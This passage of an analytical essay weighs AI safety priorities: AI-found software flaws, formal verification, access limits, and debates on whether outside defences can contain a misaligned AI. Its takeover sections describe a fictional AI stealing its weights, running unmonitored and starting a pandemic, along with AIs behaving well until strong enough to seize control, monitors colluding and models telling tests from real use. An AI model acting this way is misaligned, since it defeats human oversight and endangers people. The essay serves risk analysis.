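According to VulnCheck figures reported by Cornelißen, the share of flaws that attackers are known to exploit has stayed near 1.4 per cent. This is good evidence against the fear that attackers would use every flaw AI discovered. It also means that a security team with limited time can do a great deal by first repairing the few flaws that attackers are likely to exploit, if it can identify them.

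If attackers exploit a steady 1.4 per cent of flaws, the number exploited rises with the total, from about 670 of 48,150 flaws to about 1,400 of 100,222. Direct counts suggest a smaller increase. Greig reports that Google counted 127 exploited flaws in all of 2025 and 141 in the first eight months of 2026, a monthly rate about two-thirds higher. VulnCheck found that the number exploited within 31 days of publication held steady at roughly 200 in the first half of 2026.

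These sources probably define an exploited flaw differently. For 2025, CyberScoop reported a VulnCheck figure of 422 exploited flaws out of more than 40,000, or about 1 per cent. VulnCheck describes the share as steady, so the difference between this figure and 1.4 per cent is not good evidence that attackers have become much more successful. The number of exploited flaws has probably risen, but more slowly than the number discovered.

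Adding harmless entries to the list can also hide a real increase in the share of flaws that attackers exploit. Suppose that 20,000 of the year's 100,000 entries are old, obscure flaws that nobody would bother to attack. Without them, the 1,400 exploited flaws would make up 1.75 per cent of the list instead of 1.4 per cent. The share may also be too low because attackers have had little time to exploit flaws published this autumn, and some attacks go unnoticed for months or forever.

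The exploitation rate is even lower for flaws that Anthropic discovered. VulnCheck traced 442 CVE entries to the company and knew of attacks on two of them, or 0.45 per cent. The rate may be low because the AI is finding flaws of little use to attackers, or because maintainers heard about the flaws first, which would be a success for defenders. The percentage is consistent with both explanations. Poireault (2026) reports in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* that a VulnCheck researcher concluded in July that AI was so far doing more to help people discover flaws than to help them exploit them.

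Above all, the share does not measure harm. An attack on one program that thousands of hospitals use could do more damage than attacks on a hundred others. A count of flaws misses this difference because it weights every flaw equally, just as the risk equation misses the danger of a shared flaw. The 2021 prediction was about severity, including damage to power grids, so neither the 100,000 nor the 1.4 per cent can confirm or refute it.

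Attacks recorded in 2026 support the worry that attackers will reach AI models through the software around them. VulnCheck lists known attacks on tools for building models, on the gateways that connect programs to models, and on AI agents. Retraining a model would not fix a flaw in its gateway. These attacks are a small part of the surge, but they fit the 2021 argument better than the attacks on websites do.

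### Why a model cannot judge every use

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave a more general reason to look beyond the model. They argued that whether an AI model's output does harm usually depends on how somebody uses it, and the model often lacks that information. Developers therefore cannot prevent misuse just by training the model to refuse harmful requests.

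Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, in which a criminal's email tricks someone into opening a dangerous link or attachment. The email may be an ordinary message about a deadline at work. The danger is in the link or attachment, which the criminal need not show to the model that writes the email. A model that refused to write any such message would be useless for office work. Email providers and web browsers are better placed to stop the attack, because they can examine the attachment or the website. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that defences against misuse should lie mainly outside the model, with some exceptions.

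A maintainer and a thief can ask a model to find flaws in the same program, and the correct answer is the same for both. Refusing leaves the maintainer with an unrepaired flaw, but answering may help the thief. Anthropic responds partly by checking who is asking. Security professionals can apply through its verification programme for safeguards that allow more defensive work. The decision then depends on information about the person, which is not in the program's code.

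The argument is weaker when a request reveals its purpose, because a model can recognise, for example, that someone wants to break into a named hospital and refuse to help. AI agents also have more context than the models of 2024 usually did. An agent that works on a network for hours may notice that the network belongs to somebody else. But a user can lie about having permission, or split the job among several agents so that each part looks harmless. Better judgement by models would therefore reduce misuse but not remove the need for outside defences.

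Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is also about people who misuse a model. A model with a wrong goal could do harm without anyone misusing it, so the argument does not show that such a model would be safe if the hazards around it were reduced.

### Limits that buy time

Supporters of limits on models can reply that a temporary limit can still be useful. If defenders get a powerful model six months before attackers do, they can use it to find and repair flaws, leaving fewer for attackers to find when they get an equally good model. Project Glasswing follows this reasoning. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* describes how Anthropic has since arranged access in three tiers.

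The value of the time depends on how defenders use it. Microsoft, one of the Glasswing partners, repaired more than 5,100 flaws between January and November. Maintainers who received Anthropic's reports of flaws in open-source software repaired 629. The two numbers measure different things, and not all of Microsoft's repairs came from Glasswing, but many open-source projects lack the paid engineers that a large company can assign to a backlog.

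At the recent pace of 100 repairs a month, maintainers could fix about 600 of the flaws Anthropic has reported if a limit delayed attacks by six months. Funding enough maintainers to double that pace would add another 600 repairs in the same period. Limits and repairs are therefore more useful together, because a limit only postpones attacks if the flaws remain, and repairs may come too late without the extra time.

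Limits can keep a strong model from small maintainers who do not qualify for special access, and they stop working once somebody releases a comparable model without them. There is still a case for buying time, but these drawbacks make a delay hard to justify if nobody is funding repairs in the meantime.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

Repairing flaws one at a time leaves users vulnerable to those not yet found. Formal verification, which proves that a program cannot fail in a particular way, gives more lasting protection. Ordinary testing tries a program on some inputs, whereas a proof covers every input that meets its stated conditions, and a computer can check each step. If the proof rules out a kind of flaw, even a much more capable attacker will not find one where the proof applies.

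Such proofs used to take a great deal of work. Engineers needed 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of an operating system. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that it and a partner, Theorem, had used Claude to write machine-checkable proofs for 123 open-source libraries. A library is code that other programmers build into their own programs, so one sound library can protect many products. In some cases Claude found flaws and corrected them before completing the proof.

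Each proof covers only what it explicitly states. For example, one shows that test programs built from a library for a type of computer chip cannot crash from reading or writing the wrong part of memory. The proof applies only to programs that do one thing at a time and to inputs up to a set size, so it doesn't cover a real product that runs several tasks at once or receives a larger input.

Memory errors are common among the flaws that Anthropic has published, so ruling them out would be valuable. But the list also includes a flaw in the messaging program Rocket.Chat that let outsiders bypass the login and act as administrators, which can happen even in a program with no memory errors. To rule out flaws like this, someone would have to specify exactly who may do what, and a program proved to meet a mistaken specification would still contain the mistake.

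Each proof also applies only to a particular version of the code. When a maintainer changes the code, someone has to check that the proof still holds or write a new one, which AI may make easy enough to do routinely. Where Claude had to correct a flaw first, users remain vulnerable to it until their machines have the corrected version.

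## An AI that works against its overseers

An AI with goals its makers did not intend could exploit the same software flaws as a human hacker. If it were also far more capable than any hacker, it would be the hardest case for the 2021 argument, because the hazard would be in the model and perhaps no improvement to its surroundings could contain it. Hendrycks and Mazeika concede that if people lose control of a strong AI system, "our ability to cope may be zero".

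The risk equation then gives an unlimited risk, and half of an unlimited risk is still unlimited. So once people had lost control, it would hardly matter how well they had prepared for the aftermath. But they can make losing control less likely. The dispute is about whether work on the systems around the model helps with that, or whether only a better model does.

### The objection from superhuman AI

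Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They hold that losing control of superhuman AI is the default outcome of building it, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). Kraus (2025) explains in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* why he finds their argument unproven.

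Yudkowsky and Soares worry about a future superintelligence, which would be better than every human at almost every mental task. They expect training to give it goals, in the sense that a chess program behaves as if it wants to win, but not necessarily the goals its trainers intended. Similarly, evolution favoured humans who survived and had children, but it produced people who crave ice cream. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence with unexpected goals would have little use for people, who could not stop it. It might think thousands of times faster than people do, copy itself in minutes and use science nobody has discovered yet. They compare the conflict to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army.

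*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* illustrates this danger with a fictional AI called Sable, which steals its own weights, runs a copy that nobody monitors, gains access to biology laboratories and starts a pandemic. On this view, better security might block one of these steps, but a superintelligence would look for another way, so securing the systems around it can delay the outcome but not change it. The book's *Resources for Chapter 6* is a little milder, calling the attempt to counter or contain such an AI "a dicey affair", although the chapter's title is "We'd Lose".

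The objection may hold even if the AI is not superintelligent. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined* concludes that people would be in trouble if AI systems with human-like research and planning abilities coordinated to overthrow humanity.

The danger also depends on how strong the AI is compared with everyone else. According to *AI Can Win a Conflict Against Us*, an AI that would gain from controlling the world might obey people while it was weak, trade with them if it was about as powerful as they were, and try to seize control once it was strong enough. Years of good behaviour would then be poor evidence about its goals. By the same reasoning, a society that is harder to overpower could keep an AI obeying or trading for longer.

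### One gap or many steps

Removing half of a system's weaknesses halves the harm from random faults, but it may do much less against an opponent that searches for the ones that remain. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* calls this the "many-to-one" problem, because the defender has to secure many weaknesses and an attacker needs only one.

If a system has 100 possible weaknesses, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of being open, a random fault that strikes one of them has a 1 per cent chance of doing harm. An attacker who tries all 100 needs only one to be open, so the chance of success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. The table shows what happens when the defenders halve the chance that each weakness is open.

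| Chance that each weakness is open | Random fault does harm | Attacker tries 100 weaknesses | Attacker tries 1,000 weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 1 per cent | 63 per cent | Over 99.9 per cent |
| 0.5 per cent | 0.5 per cent | 39 per cent | 99.3 per cent |

The repairs achieve almost nothing against an attacker who can try 1,000 weaknesses. An analyst who measured vulnerability with random faults and multiplied it by the AI's strength would miss this. People's vulnerability depends on what is looking for their weaknesses, so hazard and vulnerability are no longer separate factors.

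*AI Safety Mindset* also compares the problem to computer security, but places the difficulty earlier, at the design stage. Designing a smarter-than-human AI that never becomes an adversary is hard in much the same way as protecting a code from an intelligent enemy. If the designers succeed, nobody has to find every weakness in the outside world before the AI does.

Taking over the world, however, probably requires more than one open weakness, which gives defenders the advantage because they need to stop only one step. Kraus points out that Sable has to overcome a series of obstacles, and that people could strengthen each of them. AI companies could guard their models' weights better, laboratories could tighten their security, and researchers could take warning signs more seriously, such as a model that reasons in a language nobody understands. If a takeover needs five steps and the AI has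 a 90 per cent chance at each, it succeeds 59 per cent of the time. If better defences lower each chance to 70 per cent, it succeeds only 17 per cent of the time.

A capable AI could try again by another route. If each attempt had an independent 17 per cent chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed 84 per cent of the time, but only if people did nothing after the early failures. The risk therefore depends heavily on whether people notice the first attempt and can shut the system down. Kraus suggests that cheap, fast language models could continuously review an AI's memories, outputs and emails for signs of malice. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody would know how to keep these models on humanity's side, and that the AIs could collude. Kraus thinks imperfect alignment might be enough to prevent widespread collusion.

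### Whether it matters who has the system

In their 2022 post on open problems, Hendrycks and his co-author list a different criticism without endorsing it. The criticism is that protecting AI models from theft assumes they are much safer in the right hands. If a powerful system is about equally unsafe in anyone's hands, cybersecurity will not help.

The criticism is strong if disaster is almost certain. If a careful company has a 95 per cent chance of losing control of a model and a thief has a 99 per cent chance, the theft makes little difference. At lower levels of danger, though, the number of people who have the model matters even if they are all equally likely to lose control of it. If each holder independently has a 10 per cent chance of losing control, the chance that at least one of ten holders does so is about 65 per cent.

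Copies of a model all have the same goals, so they are not fully independent. If the wrong goal leads to disaster in every copy or in none, ten holders of the model are no more dangerous than one. But theft increases the danger if disaster also depends on what each holder connects the model to and how closely they watch it.

Progress on alignment would weaken the criticism further, because a company with a well-aligned model has something to protect from hackers, who could redirect it to harmful ends. Hendrycks and his co-author acknowledge that security has a limit, since reckless groups may be able to build powerful systems without stealing any.

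### The access that people grant

An AI can do only what its connections and abilities allow, and people grant many of those connections. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, base *The Loss of Control Playbook* on this point. They set aside the question of what models can do and tend to do, because researchers do not yet understand well how these lead to a loss of control. They concentrate on three outside factors:

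- the deployment context, which is the job an AI has and the environment it works in;
- its affordances, which are the resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world;
- its permissions, which determine how far it may use them.

For example, a power company might use an AI agent to forecast demand for electricity. The power grid makes this a high-stakes context. A connection to the grid's switches would be an affordance, and the right to use them without asking an engineer would be a permission. The agent can forecast demand without either. Stix and colleagues recommend asking whether an AI needs each affordance for its task, considering everything the affordance would make possible, and keeping permissions to the minimum. Security engineers have long followed the same rule, which they call "least privilege".

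They also distinguish three degrees of losing control by how severe the harm is and how hard it is to stop. A "deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. A "bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. A "strict" loss of control is permanent and ends in human extinction. The ability to cope is certainly zero only in the strict case. In the bounded case, emergency plans and backup systems could save many lives, so Hendrycks and Mazeika's concession does not apply to every AI that escapes its overseers.

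Stix and colleagues expect restrictions to be hard to maintain. As AI improves, companies and governments will have stronger reasons to use it in high-stakes settings and give it wider access. Unless somebody manages this well, society will probably reach what they call a "state of vulnerability", in which advanced AI systems have enough access and ability to cause a loss of control, or could get them on their own. Misalignment could then trigger a loss of control, but so could a "pure malfunction" in a system with nothing wrong with its goals. They think these malfunctions might still happen occasionally even if researchers solved alignment.

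This last point supports the 2021 argument even in its hardest case. With enough access, a well-aligned AI could cause a disaster through an ordinary fault, and limiting its access would reduce the damage. But Stix and colleagues argue this only in theory and don't estimate how likely any of it is.

Their remedy also has two weaknesses against a very capable opponent. First, they warn that future systems could manipulate poorly informed users into granting more access, which would make the permission system another vulnerability to exploit. Second, the minimum access for a job may itself be dangerous. An AI that designs and trains other AIs needs large amounts of computing power and the ability to change their code, so a company that kept the AI's permissions narrow would have to give up much of the benefit. Restrictions seem more promising for the many agents with modest jobs than for the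 few systems whose jobs require great power.

### Limiting power instead of intelligence

In a 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor placed the main defences against misuse outside the model. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) applies the same idea to AI with wrong goals. They accept that AI will keep getting more capable, but focus on its power, meaning its ability to change its environment. In their view, a loss of control takes two steps: capable AI gains power, and powerful AI then acts against people. Those who fear superintelligence doubt that anybody can prevent the first step, so they work on making powerful AI safe. Narayanan and Kapoor want to prevent the first step and doubt that alignment can be the main defence against the second.

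Proponents of this argument list many ways to limit an AI's power besides having a person approve every action. Auditors can examine a system before and during its use. A "circuit breaker" can stop it automatically when it crosses a safety limit, and designers can make its actions reversible. Simple, reliable systems can oversee more capable ones. Secure infrastructure, which protects people from human attackers, would also protect them from an AI.

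Narayanan and Kapoor give several reasons for expecting this to work. Organisations try new systems on minor tasks before trusting them with important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them from a shop, its owners would shut it down long before anybody put it in charge of a factory. They regard deception by AI as an engineering problem, and defenders have an advantage because they can look inside the model. They also expect people using AI tools to be about as capable as AI working alone.

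The argument about minor tasks is the weakest of these. It works for a system that follows instructions too literally to hide its faults, but a deceptive system would do the minor tasks well. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes this objection harder to dismiss. Looking inside the model is a better answer, if researchers learn to interpret what they find. The comparison with people who use AI also assumes that their AI tools do not work against them.

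AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the views that control without alignment is enough and that AI will spread slowly through society. The speed of adoption affects control because organisations that adopt AI slowly have time to test it and restrict its access at each stage, but if competition rushes them, they may give it power before they have built the controls. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because so much of it is secret, although armed forces may have the strongest reasons to give an AI power over people.

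Hendrycks and his co-author take a position between the two camps. They note that the most intelligent agent usually cannot overpower everyone else, just as the person with the highest IQ does not rule the world. But they add that a small advantage can sometimes grow into a large one, and that a few individuals or companies increasingly dominate many fields. Tracking who owns large numbers of AI chips could help keep any one system from becoming stronger than all the others combined. They also propose limiting power by changing the model itself, training it to avoid gaining more power than it needs, though they list the objection that armed forces would hardly want such a model.

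### What a delay is worth

Stronger defences around an AI may help even if they only postpone a takeover, because researchers could use the time to find a way to align it. Suppose they will find a reliable method for aligning superhuman AI within ten years, with an equal chance in each year. If the defences hold for three years, there is a 30 per cent chance that researchers will find the method in time. If they hold for five, the chance is 50 per cent. Each extra year adds 10 percentage points, even though the defences would eventually fail.

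In one sense, any safety measure short of perfection only delays disaster. Hendrycks and Mazeika use a simple model in which an existential catastrophe has the same chance of happening each year. Cutting this chance from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent extends the average wait from about 100 years to about 1,000, which is valuable even though the catastrophe still happens eventually. But the model is too optimistic for an AI that improves and learns from failed attempts, because the AI's chance of success would rise from year to year.

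The value of a delay also depends on what companies do with it. If they use the time to build more powerful models and make no progress on alignment, they may be in a worse position when the defences fail. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that even careful work would be enough. They argue that researchers can safely study only AIs that are too weak to kill everyone, and that methods that work on those might fail on the first AI strong enough to do it. They compare this to testing a spacecraft on Earth and expecting it to survive near Mars. Kraus replies that they do not explain why there should be such a sharp divide between the two kinds of AI. If AI becomes dangerous gradually, each generation of models could help people make the next one safer.

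Kapoor and Narayanan estimate in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the leading ones, so restricting access to the leading models gives defenders only that long to prepare. That can be enough time to repair important software against criminals and hostile states, the threats they are writing about. Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (2026) expects AI to favour defenders in the long run, after a more dangerous period. A few months would help with misalignment only if researchers were already close to a solution.

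### Ten points of risk

The value of making society less vulnerable depends on how much of the total risk comes from an AI that nobody could withstand. Suppose the risk from AI is 10 points, of which 6 come from such an AI and 4 from everything else, including accidents, crime and AI systems that people could contain. Halving society's vulnerability would remove 2 of the 4 points and none of the 6. Halving the chance that anyone builds a misaligned AI that nobody could withstand would remove 3 points.

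The order reverses if the irresistible AI accounts for less than half of the risk.

| Points from an AI nobody could withstand | Points from the rest | Removed by halving vulnerability | Removed by halving the chance of such an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

The numbers are invented, and Narayanan and Kapoor would object to replacing them with real ones. They argue that there are no similar past events from which to calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe, and no precise model of how one would happen. Forecasters' estimates often differ by factors of ten or more. If the 4 points for the rest stayed fixed but the 6 could be anything from 0.6 to 60, halving the chance of an irresistible AI could remove between 0.3 and 30 points. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore use the same table as Narayanan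 and Kapoor and reach the opposite conclusion, without either pair making an arithmetic mistake.

Narayanan and Kapoor also call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could settle the question. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth, until further measurements resolved the matter. The 6 points should still count despite this uncertainty, because they could be the average of a 60 per cent chance that the irresistible AI accounts for 10 points of risk and a 40 per cent chance that it accounts for none. Halving the chance of such an AI would still remove 3 points on average. If people could find out which possibility was true before choosing the better measure, they would remove 5 points in the first case and 2 in the second, an average of 3.8, so research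 into whether the danger is real would be valuable to both sides.

The table also uses a fixed boundary between an AI that people could withstand and one they couldn't, but that boundary depends partly on the systems around the AI. An AI that could take over a world of badly secured laboratories and unmonitored computers might fail in a better-defended one. If the measures that halve vulnerability also turned a sixth of the irresistible cases into harmless failures, they would remove 3 points instead of 2, as many as halving the chance of an irresistible AI. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that better defenses would change the outcome in hardly any of these cases, because a superintelligence would be far beyond the boundary. That is more plausible for the superintelligence in their book than for the first AI that is slightly better than people at most tasks.

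### What happened by 2026

In the book's story, Sable's makers do no real safety testing and there is no meaningful regulation of AI. Kraus rightly called this implausible in December 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor say that testing for deception had already become a standard part of safety evaluations. Stix and colleagues note that California requires developers of the most advanced AI to identify and report incidents involving a loss of control, and that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers the same risk.

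These rules show that people did not ignore the danger, which makes them more likely to notice an early attempt, but a very capable AI might still succeed. The absence of a known takeover attempt is weak evidence about the goals of today's models, since an AI waiting for a better opportunity would also behave well.

If a model deceives its testers at an AI company or gets around a restriction, that is evidence that alignment is unreliable and that some controls are weak. Worries among the company's own staff also deserve attention, because staff see models before anyone else does. Both kinds of evidence make it more likely that an AI will one day work against its overseers, but they don't show whether a prepared society could stop it, because a company tests its model against its own safeguards and not against the combined defences of governments, other companies and their AI systems. To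 learn more about that, researchers would have to test the outside defences too, for example by having a team with a powerful model try to gain access to a laboratory's ordering system under controlled conditions. A successful defence would be evidence only about models as strong as the one in the test.

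## How safety effort should be divided

The problem that accounts for most of the risk is not always the best one for the next researcher to work on, because thousands of people may already be working on it, or nobody may know how to make progress. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore rated each of their twelve research problems from one to three points on each of three scales.

| Points | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability |
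|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Progress reduces the risk of catastrophes | It is one of the ten most researched topics at leading machine learning conferences | Even a large effort would probably achieve little at present |
| 2 | Progress directly reduces the risk of potential permanent catastrophes | It gets some attention at those conferences, or closely related problems get plenty | Researchers can expect steady progress |
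| 3 | Progress directly reduces the risk of more plausible permanent catastrophes | Few papers on it appear at those conferences | A large effort would achieve a lot, and some easy gains are obvious |

### The authors' own ratings

Both systemic problems got two points for importance. Three monitoring problems got three points: detecting anomalies, getting models to give honest and well-calibrated answers, and finding hidden functions. Two alignment problems also got three: teaching models human values and stopping them from gaming their goals.

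Cybersecurity did better on the other scales and was the only problem with three points for both neglectedness and tractability. Improving leaders' decisions got two points on every scale.

Hendrycks and colleagues base their case for cybersecurity on how much an additional researcher could achieve, and they rated it less important than the main alignment problems. They did not combine their three scores for each problem, but multiplying them gives cybersecurity 18 points, level with anomaly detection and ahead of the other ten problems. Decision-making gets 8. This ranking is fragile because the points only put the problems in order. If three points for importance meant ten times as much risk as two points, teaching models human values would rank far above cybersecurity.

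A year later, Hendrycks and a co-author rated a slightly different list of twelve areas.

| Systemic problem | Importance, neglectedness and tractability in 2021 | The same ratings in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 2, 3, 3 | 2, 3, 3 |
| Better decisions by leaders | 2, 2, 2 | 2, 3, 2 |
| Cooperation between AI systems and with people | Not rated | 3, 3, 1 |

In 2022, Hendrycks and his co-author gave nine of the twelve areas three points for importance. Two of the three areas that got only two points were systemic. They explained that better decisions could help with developing and using AI but would not solve any of the fundamental problems of AI safety.

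They considered cooperation the systemic problem most directly connected to humanity's survival. AI systems and people can get stuck in situations that are bad for all of them, as when two companies both skip safety tests for fear of coming second. Models that are better at cooperating might find a way out. They might also jointly restrain an AI that was trying to gain power, as long as the group was stronger than that AI.

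The ability to cooperate could also help AI systems collude against people. Hendrycks and his co-author suggest developing traits that help with cooperation but not collusion, such as a willingness to help strangers. They also list the objection that closer connections between systems let failures spread faster. They gave cooperation only one point for tractability because research on multiple AI agents that each take many steps was especially difficult in 2022. That score is probably too low now that such agents are in everyday use.

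Cybersecurity's score for neglectedness is also out of date. In 2022, Hendrycks and his co-author justified it by noting that security researchers lacked computing power. By 2026, AI was finding flaws in open-source software much faster than maintainers could repair them. Searching for flaws is no longer neglected. The neglected work is checking the findings and making the repairs, which mostly needs paid maintainers.

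The 2021 paper warned that if the whole research community followed the same ratings, the neglected problems would suddenly become overcrowded. It also noted that a popular subject can have neglected parts, and that newcomers may achieve more on a popular problem with well-defined tasks than on one where nobody knows how to begin. The ratings are therefore more useful to one person choosing a project than to a funder deciding what a thousand people should work on.

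### The case for spreading effort

In another essay from 2022, Hendrycks and his co-author compared AI safety to investing. They argued that a single researcher may do best by specialising, but a community that puts everyone on the most promising idea fails if that idea fails. They thought safety researchers had already made this mistake by concentrating on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards by trial and error, while most machine learning researchers worked on other kinds of deep learning.

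A reader objected in the comments that investors diversify to make their returns less variable, and accept a lower average return in exchange. The reader argued that safety researchers have no reason to want a steadier result. They want to make catastrophe as unlikely as possible, so each person should work wherever they reduce its probability the most.

The reader was right about variance, but spreading effort can also lower the probability of catastrophe, depending on how much each extra researcher adds. Suppose 100 researchers can work on either alignment or systemic safety. The table shows how many percentage points they would cut from the chance of catastrophe under three invented assumptions.

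| Researchers on alignment and on systemic safety | Every researcher adds the same amount | Each extra researcher adds less | Alignment work is useless with fewer than 80 researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 80 and 20 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| 70 and 30 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 1.1 |
| 50 and 50 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.4 |
| 0 and 100 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

In the first column of results, each alignment researcher removes 0.03 points of risk and each systemic researcher removes 0.02, so everyone should work on alignment. In the next column, *n* researchers working on alignment remove 0.3√*n* points, and *n* working on systemic safety remove 0.2√*n*. Alignment is still the more important field, but the first person to work on systemic safety removes about 13 times as much risk as the hundredth person to work on alignment. The exact division makes little difference as long as both fields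 get a reasonable share.

The last column shows what happens if alignment has to be nearly complete before it is any use, a possibility the reader also raised. In this case, either 80 or 100 alignment researchers remove 3 points, but 79 remove none. An even split would then be a serious mistake, because it would leave alignment unfinished. The reader expected each extra researcher to add more than the last while a field is tiny, because research is hard to do alone, and less than the last later on. Nobody knows which stage alignment has reached, so the table doesn't show how many people should move.

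Diversification also helps when several approaches could work and one success is enough. If all the researchers pursue one approach with a 50 per cent chance of success, they fail half the time. If they split into two groups that pursue independent approaches, and each group still has a 50 per cent chance, at least one succeeds 75 per cent of the time. But if halving the number of researchers also halves the chance of success, at least one group succeeds only 44 per cent of the time, so it is better to stay together. The reader accepted a related argument for variety, that research on several subjects shows which ones deserve more people.

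Hendrycks and his co-author also argued that concentrating on one factor in a system whose factors multiply amounts to setting all the others to zero. That is too strong, because a factor that nobody works on usually stays roughly where it is. Effort should still go first to whichever factor is easiest to halve.

The argument works better when several things must all go right. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that researchers find a way to align a powerful AI, but only a 10 per cent chance that the company building the AI uses it. The chance of a good outcome is then 9 per cent. Perfecting the research would raise it to 10 per cent, while doubling the chance that the company uses the method would raise it to 18 per cent. If the two chances were reversed, the research would deserve the extra effort. The weakest condition deserves the most attention, and people who favour alignment disagree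 with those who favour systemic safety about which condition that is.

Some work should also start early because it takes a long time to test. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a proof of the four colour theorem that went unchallenged for years before somebody found a flaw. A method for protecting AI models could have a similar hidden flaw. This is a reason to have at least a few people work on each serious problem now, but not to assign the same number of people to every problem.

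### Who should do the work

The best division of labour depends on what each person would give up by working on one problem instead of another. Suppose that in a year a machine learning researcher can do 4 units of good in alignment or 3 in cybersecurity, while a security engineer can do 1 in alignment or 2 in cybersecurity. Although the researcher is better at both, together they do 6 units of good if the researcher works on alignment and the engineer on cybersecurity, compared with 4 if they swap.

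The 2021 argument includes a call for machine learning researchers to take up cybersecurity. This part of the argument has a problem, because banks, software companies and governments already employ large numbers of security engineers. The neglectedness scale doesn't count them, because it measures only how much attention a problem gets at machine learning conferences. In 2022, Hendrycks and his co-author gave cyberdefence top marks for tractability, partly because it may not need any new fundamental research. But if it doesn't, engineers can more easily do the work without much help from researchers.

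Machine learning researchers are still hard to replace for some of the work. For example, detecting that an AI agent has started to behave strangely requires knowing how such agents normally behave. Researchers could also build tools that separate real flaws from false ones before a report reaches a maintainer. Other work, such as repairing a water company's pump controllers, is a job for engineers who know the equipment.

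Some useful work will not get done unless governments pay for it or require it. As Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report*, the benefits of resilience are spread so widely that each company has little reason to pay for it. AI developers also bear only part of the harm their products may cause. Governments can encourage investment by offering tax credits or promising to buy a defensive product once it exists, and they can make neglect more expensive through liability law. They can also fund the work themselves, as the US defence research agency DARPA is doing with a project to translate old programs from the programming language C into Rust, which would remove a common type of memory error.

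*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, read each other's reasons and can change their answers. The 272 participants considered who is responsible for 24 kinds of risk from AI. For nearly every kind, they assigned the most responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They rated users and the affected public as the most vulnerable but only minimally to moderately responsible.

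Saeri and colleagues argue that a safeguard in a model can reduce many risks at once, while action by the model's users would often come too late or on too small a scale. This supports work on models more than on their surroundings. But they also expect competition to discourage developers from taking precautions, so somebody outside the companies has to change the incentives. The experts' answers therefore favour safer models and better rules over asking each hospital or household to protect itself.

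But responsibility is a poor guide to where extra money would do the most good. The experts' ratings combined who ought to act, who is able to act and whose failure to act would cause the harm. A company responsible for a dangerous product may already have plenty of money to fix it. A donation would probably achieve more if it went to a volunteer who maintains a widely used program and has no money, even though the volunteer isn't responsible for the danger.

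### Where the money goes

Bengio and colleagues list several recent commitments to resilience, which they define as the ability of a society's systems to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks and harms.

| Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion | Several causes, including technical solutions for AI resilience |
| OpenAI | $50 million | Public understanding of AI, community innovation and economic opportunity |
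| Anthropic | $10 million | Research and policy ideas on the economic effects of AI |
| UK AI Security Institute | Up to £4 million | Grants of up to £200,000 each for projects that protect societal systems |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $2 million | Research on subjects such as labelling AI-generated media, and education about risks |

The total depends almost entirely on how the OpenAI Foundation divides its pledge. If 1 per cent goes to resilience, that is $250 million, about four times the other three company commitments combined. A 10 per cent share would be about 40 times those commitments.

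Little of the rest goes to the work Hendrycks and colleagues proposed. Teaching people about AI and studying its effects on jobs are worthwhile, but neither would repair a hospital's software or help a president judge a false alarm. The British grants are closer to what they proposed, but £4 million would fund only 20 projects at the maximum grant size.

Bengio and colleagues call these investments small compared with spending on AI itself. Private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024, and OpenAI's Stargate project involves pledges of $500 billion for infrastructure over four years. This suggests that the industry could afford far more resilience, but a funder choosing between resilience and alignment would also need to know how much is spent on alignment. Grants are a poor basis for estimating that, because AI companies do much of their alignment work with their own staff,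 just as banks and hospitals pay for security out of their ordinary budgets.

Counting papers has a similar problem. It would make systemic safety look more neglected than it is, because a maintainer who repairs a flaw doesn't usually write a paper about it, and neither does a power company that practises running the grid by hand. Citations work reasonably well for comparing two academic subjects. Hendrycks and his co-author used them to show how unevenly researchers had spread their attention by 2022. The most cited paper on detecting anomalies had a little over 1,000 citations, while one on attacks that fool models had more than 10,000.

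### Finding the weak points

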